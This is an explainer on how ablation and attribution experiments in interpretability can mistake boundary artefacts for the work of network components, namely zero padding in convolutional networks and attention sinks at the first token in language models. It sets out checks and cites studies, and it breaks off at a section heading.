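# Boundary artefacts in ablation and attribution: how to tell them from the work of a network's components

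## What ablation and attribution measure, and what a boundary artefact is

Interpretability researchers try to work out which of a neural network's many small calculations produce which behaviour. They often use two methods, ablation and attribution. In ablation, they disable one part of the network, or hide part of the input, and measure how the output changes. In attribution, they give each part a score for how much it contributed, often estimated without disabling anything. Both methods can produce boundary artefacts, which are results credited to a part of the network that really come from the border of an image, the first token of a text, the outline of a mask, or an internal value forced outside the range in which the network normally works.

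### Components

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats the network as a graph in which each node is one intermediate calculation and an arrow joins two nodes when one feeds directly into the other. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. A node can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron at one position in a text. A node's activation is the value it takes on a given input.

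The convolutional filter, a common component of image networks, is a small grid of weights (often three by three) that slides across the image. At each location the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The Prewitt filter, a classic edge detector, has −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Its output is 0 over a patch of even brightness, because the two outer columns cancel, and large over a vertical edge that runs from dark on the left to bright on the right. Where the grid extends past the border of the image, most networks fill the missing pixels with zeros, which is known as padding.

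Language models built on the transformer architecture read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each position in the sequence. That vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers; every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position to another, in three steps:

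1. For each position *i*, with residual-stream vector *x*ᵢ, the head computes a value vector *v*ᵢ = *W*ᵥ*x*ᵢ.
2. It mixes the value vectors into *r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*.
3. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix *W*ₒ and adds the product to the residual stream at position *i*.

The shares *A*ᵢⱼ come from softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights summing to one. A head therefore always distributes the same total attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

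Since the heads in a layer add their outputs, a researcher can delete one head's term and leave the others unchanged if the deletion happens before the output matrix mixes them. This is easy to get wrong in code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural-looking implementation that zeroes channels in the attention module's output, where each channel already contains contributions from every head.

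Neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for components that are not parts of the architecture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at a time. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people prefer this term to "feature", which already has too many meanings. It also reports that when GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of its compute. Ablating a latent therefore removes part of an imperfect approximation of the network's activations.

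### The counterfactual question

Ablation and attribution both concern a run of the network that did not happen: what would the output have been without this component's contribution? Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, draw the contrast with attention maps, which show where a head looked but leave open whether it mattered. For a component *n*, an input *x* and a metric *L* (say, the probability of the right answer), the effect of an ablation is

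effect(*n*) = *L*(output on *x* with *n* set to *v*) − *L*(output on *x*).

Two things in this formula cause most of the trouble. The network recomputes everything downstream of *n*, so the effect includes whatever later components do with the altered value. And there has to be a *v*. No number means "absent" to a network, so the experimenter has to pick one:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
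- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the component's activation on a different input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, though it looks like the obvious replacement value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference data among the choices that change the outcome and that experimenters often leave unstated.

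Activation patching addresses the same question using a pair of inputs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives resample ablation as another name for the technique; the difference is mostly whether one thinks of the copied value as noise or as signal. Patching cannot detect whatever the two prompts share. Sharkey and colleagues point out that swapping activations between a question about France and one about Italy can locate what separates Paris from Rome, but not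 the part of the computation that determines that the answer should be a city.

Testing every component this way takes one forward pass each, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. Attribution methods save the expense by estimating. The version that approximates activation patching multiplies the change a patch would make to an activation by the slope of the metric at that activation:

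estimate(*n*) = (*n*(*x*′) − *n*(*x*)) · ∂*L*/∂*n*,

where *x*′ is the other input and the slope is the one at the original activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all components at once. It is a straight-line extrapolation, and so only as good as the assumption that the network responds in a straight line between *n*(*x*) and *n*(*x*′).

### Where the boundaries are

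A boundary artefact is a measured effect that a researcher credits to a component but that comes from an edge of the input, the sequence, a mask, or the usual range of activations. Some of these edges exist before anyone intervenes. For example, if a blank image has brightness 1 everywhere and zero padding around it, the Prewitt filter outputs 0 inside the image. Along the left border, away from the corners, the filter's left column lies on padding and its right column on pixels of value 1, so the output is 3. Along the right border it is −3. An ablation that removes this response can change the network's output, even though the image contains no edges.

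The problem can reach even the middle of the picture, because each further layer of three-by-three filters can carry the influence of the padding one step inwards. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports visibly different activations at the image centre when the padding is removed. The counterpart in text is position 0, the first place in the sequence. In a model that reads left to right, nothing comes before it, and in many models it acts as an attention sink, receiving a large share of attention whatever token is there.

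Experimenters add other edges themselves. A grey square placed over a dog's face hides the face but also adds four straight edges to the picture, which edge filters detect. The same can happen inside the network. If a neuron's activation is between 4 and 5 on ordinary text, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they did not receive in training, and their response to that value becomes part of the measured effect.

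A researcher can find a response to padding or to position 0 by inspecting the original network before ablating anything. A mask outline or an out-of-range activation exists only in the altered run, so detecting it requires repeating the experiment with a different intervention.

Flat regions also occur at the extremes of a function, but they are a separate problem from boundary artefacts because no edge produces a response. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, softmax is saturated, so small changes in the scores barely move the weights. The gradient estimate is then close to zero, even if the actual patch would shift the attention elsewhere and change the answer. In that case the attribution has missed a real contribution, which carrying out the patch reveals.

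### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that ablating a filter in an image classifier lowers the score for "dog", and the researcher concludes that the filter detects dogs' ears. The rival explanation is that it responded to the zeros around the picture. The two disagree about what happens next:

| What the experimenter changes | If a boundary produces the effect | If the filter's work on ears produces it |
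|---|---|---|
| Moves the boundary relative to the content | The effect moves with the boundary | The effect stays with the ears |
| Removes the content, e.g. with a blank image | An effect remains | The effect disappears |
| Ablates unrelated filters in the same way | They show a similar effect | Most show little |
| Removes the boundary, e.g. by mirroring pixels into the padding | The effect shrinks | The effect largely survives |

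None of these is decisive alone. Photographers tend to put dogs in the middle of the frame, so content and position go together in most datasets, and an effect that follows one will seem to follow the other. A blank image is an odd input for a classifier. Removing the boundary can also disturb much more than the boundary. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) switched an entire network from zero padding to mirrored padding. The class probabilities changed more than when they switched a small set of filters, with no pattern in which classes gained or lost, and they attributed the extra change to noise. An effect may therefore shrink under such a change because the whole network got worse.

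### Components that really do detect a boundary

A third possibility, missing from the table, is that the component's job is to respond to the boundary. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for such filters in three standard image classifiers. For each filter, they compared the activations along the four borders with those in the centre, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. Ordinary edge detectors also score high on this comparison, because zero padding creates an edge along the whole border, while most of the centre has no edges. So they compared the border activations again with only the most extreme activations from the centre, and kept the filters whose border response still stood out. These were about 2% of the filters: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. In the examples they show, the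 distinctive border response disappears when mirrored pixels replace the zeros.

These filters affect the network's output. When the 81 filters in ResNet-50 used mirrored padding and all the others kept zero padding, the total probability assigned to "drum" across the validation images fell by 9%, and the total for "cheetah" rose by 10%. Making the same change to a random set of 81 other filters, distributed across the layers in the same proportions, had little effect. The raw scores shifted by about 4 units or more for some 5,000 images when the original 81 filters were changed, compared with about 13 images for the random set. This difference follows partly from how the filters were selected, since the random set excluded those chosen for reacting to padding, but the selection did not guarantee that the reaction would reach the class scores. The effect on predicted labels was small, with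 the altered and original networks disagreeing on only 67 of the 5,000 most affected images.

If a researcher ablates one of these filters, sees the score for "drum" fall and reports a drum detector, they are right that the filter contributed to the score but wrong about its function. Three of the four tests in the table would give the same result as for an artefact, because a filter that detects the border responds wherever the border is, responds on a blank image and stops responding when the zeros are removed. Only the comparison with unrelated filters distinguishes a border detector from an artefact.

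Even "detects the border" may be too strong a description. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expect that a row of zeros anywhere in the picture would activate these filters, though they did not test it. If they are right, the filters respond to strips of zeros, which in ordinary photographs lie at the border. Sharkey and colleagues ask researchers to treat any description of a component's function as a hypothesis until it has predicted something new. Inserting a row of zeros into a picture would be an easy way to test this one.

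### Redundancy

Ablation has another well-known weakness that is easy to confuse with boundary effects. Other components may compensate for the missing one, making an important component look dispensable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and three heads contribute heavily to that prediction. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is 2.57 in logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

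That surplus is the mark of redundancy and can be explained without a boundary. Gong and colleagues used it to find backups. They measured each head's ablation effect with the three main heads present and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they instead removed other trios of heads, matched to the original trio in depth and in the damage their removal did, the score dropped to about 0.40. So the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads. If the ablation had merely pushed the network out of its usual range, one would expect a general reaction to being disturbed, which would have appeared with the other trios as well.

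Compensation can occur without the rest of the network reacting to the ablation. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score on one input and −1 on another, and the network answers "yes" when the total is above 0.5. On the first input the total is 2. Setting either component to zero lowers the total to 1, so the answer is still "yes" and each component looks unnecessary. Patching either component with its value from the second input lowers the total to 0, so the answer flips and each component looks decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases that show this pattern without any repair mechanism.

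Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair in trained language models also reflects activity that was present before ablation. They had four models judge statements true or false and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then gradually moved those neurons' activations from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion, and 52 of these opposed the neurons. On this account, a backup was already opposing the neurons in the intact model, and ablation removes what it was opposing. This is in tension with Gong and colleagues' description of backups as "dormant". The evidence comes mainly from one task, measured at one answer position.

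It does show how redundancy and boundary effects can both contribute to a single measurement. If later components respond in proportion to how far an activation moves, a replacement value well outside the usual range can exaggerate both the damage and the compensation. Repeating the ablation with a value the component takes on a real input helps to separate the two, because this should remove the part due to the extreme value and leave the redundancy.

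## Testing for image-border and padding effects

In a convolutional network, border effects usually come from zero padding, and a researcher can look for them before ablating anything. For a filter said to detect an object, the researcher can run four checks based on the arithmetic of padding.

### How padding changes a filter's output

Suppose a three-by-three filter averages the nine values under it, and every pixel in the image is 1. Away from the border, the output is 1. At an edge, three of the nine positions lie on padding filled with zeros, so the output is 6/9. At a corner, five positions lie on padding, so the output is 4/9. The grid of outputs, called the filter's feature map, therefore has a border of lower values that is not in the image.

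A second averaging layer pads this map with zeros again. In the outermost row, away from the corners, it averages a row of zeros, a row of 6/9 and a row of 1s, which gives 5/9. One row further in, it averages a row of 6/9 and two rows of 1s, which gives 8/9. The frame is now two pixels deep, and every further layer deepens it by one:

| Distance from the edge | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
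|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outermost row) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In real networks the disturbance reaches the middle sooner, because some layers shrink the map. A filter with stride 2 moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width. After five such layers, a 224-pixel image becomes a map 7 cells wide, whose centre is three steps from the border.

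Border pixels also have less influence on the output. A three-by-three filter covers an interior pixel in nine positions but a corner pixel in only four. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) counted the routes from each pixel to the last convolutional layer by setting every weight to 1, and found that pixels near the border had fewer routes under zero padding. A gradient-based attribution can therefore give an object a lower score just because it is near the border.

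### Why the four sides can differ

An image 224 pixels wide, with one column of padding on each side, has 226 columns, numbered 0 to 225. Columns 0 and 225 are padding. A three-wide filter with stride 2 covers columns 0–2, then 2–4, and so on up to 222–224. Another step would need column 226, which does not exist, so the filter never covers the padding in column 225. With the same padding, an image 225 pixels wide has columns 0 to 226, and the last placement, 224–226, includes the right-hand padding. The same happens vertically with the bottom row of padding.

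In a network that halves the width five times, the widths run 224, 112, 56, 28, 14, 7. Every halving starts from an even number, so the imbalance recurs each time. If the input is 225 wide, the widths run 225, 113, 57, 29, 15, 8, and the padding stays balanced. The same is true of any input width of the form 32*a* + 1.

During training at 224 pixels, filters in the stride-2 layers cover padding zeros on the left and top more often than on the right and bottom, and their weights adapt. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the filters in each layer of three ResNet classifiers and found that a few of the averages near these layers were lopsided. Retraining at 225 pixels, with an extra line of constant pixels on a randomly chosen side, removed most of the lopsidedness and raised accuracy in all five networks tested, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Feeding 225-pixel images to a network trained at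 224 would even out the padding but leave the skewed weights in place.

### Blind spots in a traffic-light detector

*Mind the Pad* began with a detector that found a small traffic light in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next, after a slight vertical shift. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the feature maps of the 512 filters that the detector uses for small objects. The averages contained straight lines that matched nothing in the street scenes.

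To isolate the lines, they gave the detector an image of zeros. The first layer's average map was uniform because the image and its padding were both zero. But each filter adds a constant, its bias, so the second layer received non-zero values surrounded by zero padding. Its average map had a one-pixel frame, with lower values on the left border and higher values on the other three. By the eighth layer, the lines had begun to spread inwards.

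On this blank image, the detector gave lower traffic-light scores to a band near the top than to the rest. In a real scene, a clearly visible light in that band scored only 7%, far below the cutoff for a detection, and moving the scene up or down restored a high score. The researchers then placed a single light at one location after another, and the detector failed in the same band that the blank image had revealed.

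Mirroring pixels into the padding made the scores nearly uniform, apart from a regular ripple due to the spacing of the detector's candidate boxes. Retraining with mirrored padding raised average precision, a summary of detection accuracy, from 49.6% to 57% at the usual overlap requirement. The right and bottom borders remained difficult because the image size still made the padding uneven. Two other methods also reduced the lines: circular padding, which copies values from the opposite side of the image, and partial convolution, which treats padded pixels as missing and scales the output up to compensate.

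### Accuracy by distance from the border

A network can also use padding to get information about location. As *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains, a patch that includes padding can only have come from certain places in an image. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) measured how much location information networks retain. The researchers froze a trained VGG-16 classifier and trained a small module to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the classifier's features. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 with the classifier's padding and 0.38 without it. When the module was applied directly to images, the correlation was 0.01.

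They then tested how performance varies with distance from the border. They pasted small photographs into one cell of a grid on a plain canvas, trained classifiers with and without padding, and tested every cell. Averaged over cells equally far from the border, the drop in accuracy from removing padding was largest in the outermost ring. It shrank towards the centre but did not vanish. On a white canvas of 13 by 13 cells, overall accuracy was 79.7% with zero padding and 24.9% without. On a black canvas the figures were 81.7% and 78.8%, because black pixels are zeros and so act as zero padding.

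These comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they show what padding allows a network to learn but cannot measure how much any one filter depends on it. Removing padding also shrinks the feature maps. The authors stretched them back to their original size, which shifts their content by different amounts at different locations, so some of the loss may come from the stretching.

Mirrored padding avoids that problem, so it is a better choice for a padding test than removing the padding. On street scenes, where the network had to label every pixel, the overlap between predicted and true regions in the outer 5% of the image was 72.6% with zeros, 71.9% with mirrored pixels and 63.7% with no padding. On textures, where location should not matter, mirrored padding did better than zeros. For example, a ResNet-50 scored 85.0% with mirrored padding and 81.7% with zeros on photographs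 of ground surfaces.

A uniform response to a blank image does not rule out location information on real images. Partial convolution would scale the 6/9 at the edge of the averaging example back up to 1, leaving no frame. Yet in a five-layer network, *Position, Padding and Predictions* recovered horizontal position about as well with partial convolution as with zero padding (correlations of 0.42 and 0.41, against 0.21 with mirrored padding).

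### How many filters specialise in padding

In 2023 Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested single filters rather than whole networks, using the two-stage comparison described earlier. One ResNet-50 filter scored 0.53 against the whole centre but 0 against the centre's most extreme activations, which identifies it as an ordinary edge detector. Filters that passed a threshold of 0.5 in both comparisons made up 1.7% of those examined in GoogLeNet, 2.0% in ResNet-50 and 2.7% in MobileNetV3. The paper therefore estimates that 1 to 3% of filters specialise in padding.

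The estimate depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the ResNet-50 count from 81 to 193. Nearly half of the original 81 are in the last two layers examined, where the maps are small and the comparison is less reliable. The method can also miss filters that receive border information from earlier layers. One example in the paper is a filter that responds along the second row from the top, where its window contains no padding. The 1 to 3% covers only specialists. Padding also alters the border output of many other filters, as it does for the averaging filter.

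### Four checks on one filter

Suppose a researcher ablates a filter in a classifier's last convolutional layer, sees the score for "dog" fall, and concludes that the filter detects dogs' ears. The filter's feature map has 14 by 14 cells. In one photograph, the four cells over the ears each have an activation of 5, the 14 cells in the left-hand column each have 3, and the rest have 0. The classifier averages the map before scoring, so the filter's contribution to the score is proportional to the total activation, 62. The border cells supply 42 of the 62, so they account for about two-thirds of the ablation effect.

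| Input or change | Ear cells | Left-hand column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 20 | 42 | 62 |
| 1. Blank image | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| 2. Average over many dog photographs | 20, spread over many cells | 42 | 62 |
| 3. Mirrored padding | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 4. Dog moved four cells to the right | 20, four cells further right | 42 | 62 |

The first test is to run a blank image through the network. A filter that responded only to ears would give a uniform map, but here the column remains. A constant grey image is useful as well as one of zeros, because an image of zeros hides the effect of padding in the first layer. The test cannot detect padding effects in a network trained with mirrored padding that includes the border pixels, because a constant image stays constant through every layer. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the maps of 30 random images instead.

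The next step is to average the filter's map by location over many photographs. A straight line along one side suggests padding, but a broad bright region may only reflect where photographers place dogs. Flipping every photograph left to right helps distinguish the two, because a pattern due to content moves to the other side while a line due to padding stays where it was.

The researcher should then change the padding to mirrored pixels, keeping the weights fixed, and repeat the ablation. In the example, the effect falls by two-thirds. Changing the padding in this filter alone tests its direct response to zeros. If the column comes from an earlier layer, it will remain until that layer's padding is changed too. Changing the padding more widely disturbs more of the rest of the network, so the researcher should also try the padding change on a random set of filters, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues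 did.

The last test moves the same dog away from the border. The ear response moves with the dog and the column stays where it was, but the total is 62 both times, so someone who looked only at the class score would miss the border response. The problem shows up in the score when the border interferes with the object itself, as it did for the traffic light. Comparing the ablation effect at both locations requires the two-by-two design described under matched controls.

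If each cell of the map covers 16 pixels, the dog should move by a multiple of 16 pixels, or it will fall differently on the network's sampling grid. Moving the crop within a larger photograph avoids leaving a blank strip, whose edge the filters could detect as they would a mask's. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) shifted small images by one pixel, filled the gap with zeros and found the same predicted class in 85% of tests. Failures were concentrated among diagonal shifts. The network used stride 1 and averaged over the whole map, so only the border could have changed the predicted class. But each shift also pushed a row or column of pixels out of the image, so the result does not separate the effect of losing those pixels from the effect of padding.

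In the worked example, the checks support a narrower claim than the researcher's. The filter responds to ears, and ears account for a third of its ablation effect.

### What still holds in recent networks

Uneven padding persists in widely used models. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, found the same lopsided filters in the pretrained ResNets that ship with TorchVision. When they retrained a network that labels every pixel, using partial convolution, agreement between its labels for an image and for the flipped image rose from 91.4% to 93.6%. Agreement under shifts rose from 95.4% to 98.1%, and accuracy barely changed. Lopsided filters alone do not prove a padding effect, because a VGG-16 trained to count heads also had less symmetric filters, and VGG networks do not pad when they shrink their maps. Sharp drops in symmetry at stride-2 layers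 are better evidence.

*Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) reports that padding with either zeros or repeated edge values caused errors at the boundary of simulations of the Earth's mantle. These errors grew into false bubbles of hot material and destabilised the simulation. The model was then changed to use separate learned filters for edges and corners. Leng and Thiyagalingam (2023) point out in *Padding-free Convolution based on Preservation of Differential Characteristics of Kernels* that this approach is computationally demanding, because a three-by-three filter needs eight extra versions. They add that no method can be best for all data, because the information beyond the border is missing.

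Discarding the outer part of the output takes less work. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) found that, in a network that sharpens images tile by tile, cropping five pixels removed the visible seams and evened out the differences between padding methods. An interpretability researcher can likewise measure a filter only on central cells, but in a deep classifier the border effects may have reached those cells too.

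Some networks may make good use of the border. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone-navigation network that performed about as well after its designers removed its explicit location information. They attribute this to zero padding, which already supplies location.

Vision transformers need different tests because the standard design cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, so it has no padding to swap. Location comes from built-in position encodings. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measure the influence of these encodings by shuffling them among patches and comparing the encodings' attribution score with the image's. They also warn that shift tests depend on patch size. A shift by a whole number of patches changes only the positions of the patches, while any other shift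 also changes their contents.

Blank inputs and averages by location remain useful. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which artefacts in these models resembled the response to an image of zeros. Its own test used microscope images of uniform materials, which have no sky at the top or subject in the middle. A linear fit to the features of DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, recovered location with an *R*² of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Some channels formed a smooth gradient across the image whatever it showed. DINOv3 and a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches had similar biases, but those in DeiT, CLIP and EVA02 were much weaker. If ablating such a channel in DINOv2 makes an object harder to find, the channel may have carried information only about the object's location.

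## Testing for first-token effects in language models

Although text has no border of zeros, its beginning affects a language model in two ways that a researcher can mistake for a component's function. An attention sink forms at position 0, and heads tend to produce longer vectors near the start of a text than further on.

### Why position 0 is special

Models that generate text one token at a time use a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. At position 0, softmax therefore has only one score, and it returns a weight of 1 whatever that score is. An attention head's output at this position is the token's own value vector multiplied by the output matrix. The head's output combines two value vectors at position 1 and 51 at position 50.

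The mask also makes position 0 the only position every token can attend to. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and position 0 is always available. If 0.95 of the attention goes there and that position's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

If position 0 holds a BOS token, the text cannot influence that position, so its residual-stream vector at any given layer is the same for every text.

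### Measuring a sink

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) score each head by the average attention that position 0 receives. For a text of *T* tokens, the sink score is

*S* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *A*ₜ₀, with *t* running from 0 to *T* − 1,

where *A*ₜ₀ is the share of attention that position *t* gives to position 0. A score of 0.9 means that tokens give position 0 an average of 90% of their attention in that head. Other studies report a sink rate, which is the share of a model's heads whose score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3.

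Short texts inflate the score. A head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens gives position 0 weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average to a score of 0.52. It scores 0.21 on 16 tokens and 0.07 on 64, so with a threshold of 0.2 it would count as a sink on the 16-token text. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) got this false positive at the same length and threshold in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. Researchers should compare scores only between texts of equal length, or count only the attention from the second half of the text, where an even head gives position 0 very little.

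### Token or position?

A head that attends heavily to a BOS token at position 0 could be responding to the token or to its position. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) separated these two explanations in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which adds a learned positional vector to each token's embedding. They used 300 passages of prose, maths and code, each 40 tokens long, and measured the average attention from the second half of each passage to its first token.

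| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Set the constant part of every query to zero | 0.251 |
| Set three key-matrix columns to zero, chosen for reading the positional signal | 0.367 |
| Set three random key-matrix columns to zero | 0.563 |

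The sink survives without the token's identity but almost disappears without the first positional vector. The lower rows of the table help to explain why. GPT-2's first feed-forward layer turns the first positional vector into one with a few extremely large values. Every query in later layers contains a learned constant that, combined with the key weights, gives those large values a high score. This raises every token's attention score for position 0 by the same amount. Swapping the transformed vectors between the first and 28th positions reduced attention to the first token to 0.035, while swapping the raw positional vectors at the same point in the network left it at 0.557.

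Most newer models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In three such models whose input normally starts with a BOS token, Kiya and colleagues swapped that token with the one in 16th position. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at each position, before and after the swap.

| Model | First place | 16th place |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% → 92% | 0% → 76% |
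| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% → 89% | 0% → 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% → 17% | 0% → 64% |

In the two Llama models, the BOS token and the first position each produce an attention sink. An ordinary word in first position attracts nearly as much attention as the BOS token did there, and the BOS token still attracts attention in its new position. In Mistral, most of the sink moves with the BOS token.

The rotation does not seem to cause the positional part. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, the sink rate in Llama-3.2-3B, run without a BOS token, went from 92% to 91%. They then forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as position 0 always does. The sink rate there rose from below 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. Applying the change to the first three layers alone produced at least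 90% of the effect.

According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), attending only to itself makes the first token a sink because an unmixed value vector keeps a more consistent direction than an average of many different ones. The feed-forward layers can detect and amplify this direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, two layers are enough to turn whatever word comes first into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, and later heads attend to that direction.

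Removing the BOS token from the same model lowered the sink rate over all layers from 93.7% to 89.4%. When the first two layers were excluded, the rate was about 95.4% with or without the token. In Mistral, removing the token lowered the rate from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to training with a sliding window, in which each token can attend to only a limited stretch of earlier text. The first token soon falls outside the window, so the model is less likely to learn a sink that depends on first position. Their evidence is indirect. They cite models that combine sliding-window and full-attention layers and have sinks only in the full-attention layers, but they did not train the same model both ways.

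GPT-2 also differs from the Llama models in that its sink disappeared when Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the positional vector, even though position 0 still attended only to itself. They also note that other models develop sinks without the constant in the query, without feed-forward layers or without any positional encoding. Researchers therefore have to test the model they are studying, since the cause of the sink in one model is weak evidence of the cause in another.

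### Repeating the first token

If an unmixed value vector marks the first position, repeating the first token should make that position harder to distinguish, because an average of identical vectors is the same vector. Kiya and colleagues tested sequences of one word repeated 64 times. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position developed the oversized activations normally found at the first, and attention spread across all of them, so the sink rate at the first position was zero. Putting one different word in the second position restored it to 80%. The effect was weaker in Mistral (16%) and absent at this threshold in Pythia-1B.

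Peng and colleagues repeated only the opening token, up to eight times, and measured how well the model predicted the rest of an ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, repeating the BOS token raised the prediction loss from 2.66 to 2.93. Without a BOS token, repeating the first word raised it from 2.79 to 2.90. They conclude that an attention sink based on position is more stable than one based on the BOS embedding. But eight BOS tokens in a row are also a much stranger input than a repeated word, which could explain the larger increase in loss.

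### What happens when sink heads are removed

Sok and colleagues tested whether heads with high sink scores contribute to a model's accuracy. They deleted heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024) and Qwen3-4B (1,152) by zeroing each head's part of the output matrix, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy stayed close to the intact model's whenever the deleted head had a high score. Deleting low-scoring heads gave more varied results, with occasional drops, mostly in Gemma.

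The pattern is clearest in deep layers. In Llama's early layers, some deletions reduced accuracy even where sink scores were high. In the early layers of Qwen and Gemma, deletions had little effect despite low scores, so a low score does not identify an important head either.

They then removed the highest-scoring heads together, leaving the first and last layers intact. The next table gives the results for removing 12.5% of the heads. The average covers eight multiple-choice tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and GSM8K is a set of multi-step school maths problems.

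| Model | Average accuracy | Perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.21 → 11.27 | 0.392 → 0.263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.669 | 7.71 → 11.25 | 0.491 → 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.31 → 19.87 | 0.861 → 0.317 |

The heads look dispensable on multiple-choice tests, but without them Qwen loses almost two-thirds of its accuracy on maths. With 25% removed, Llama's average score falls to 0.631 and its perplexity rises to 20.55. A rival method that picks components by their weights and activations gave Llama a lower perplexity, 10.75, but also a lower average score, 0.572, so which set of components looks more expendable depends on the metric.

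One reason for the discrepancy may be that Sok and colleagues measured the scores on MMLU, at the point where the model starts its answer. A head that contributes little there may contribute more halfway through a calculation. Redundancy could also hide a head's contribution until its substitutes are removed, as with GPT-2's backup heads. Setting many sink heads to zero also removes constants that later layers depend on, if those heads add nearly the same vector on every input. Replacing each head with its average output would keep those constants, provided that the extreme activations at position 0 do not distort the average.

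High sink scores cluster in deep layers, where earlier pruning studies had already found that heads and whole layers matter less, which further complicates the interpretation. Sok and colleagues compared their selection with components chosen by weight size and by weights combined with activations. Comparing it with random heads from the same layers would show how much information the sink score adds beyond a head's depth.

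### Why attention to position 0 says little about importance

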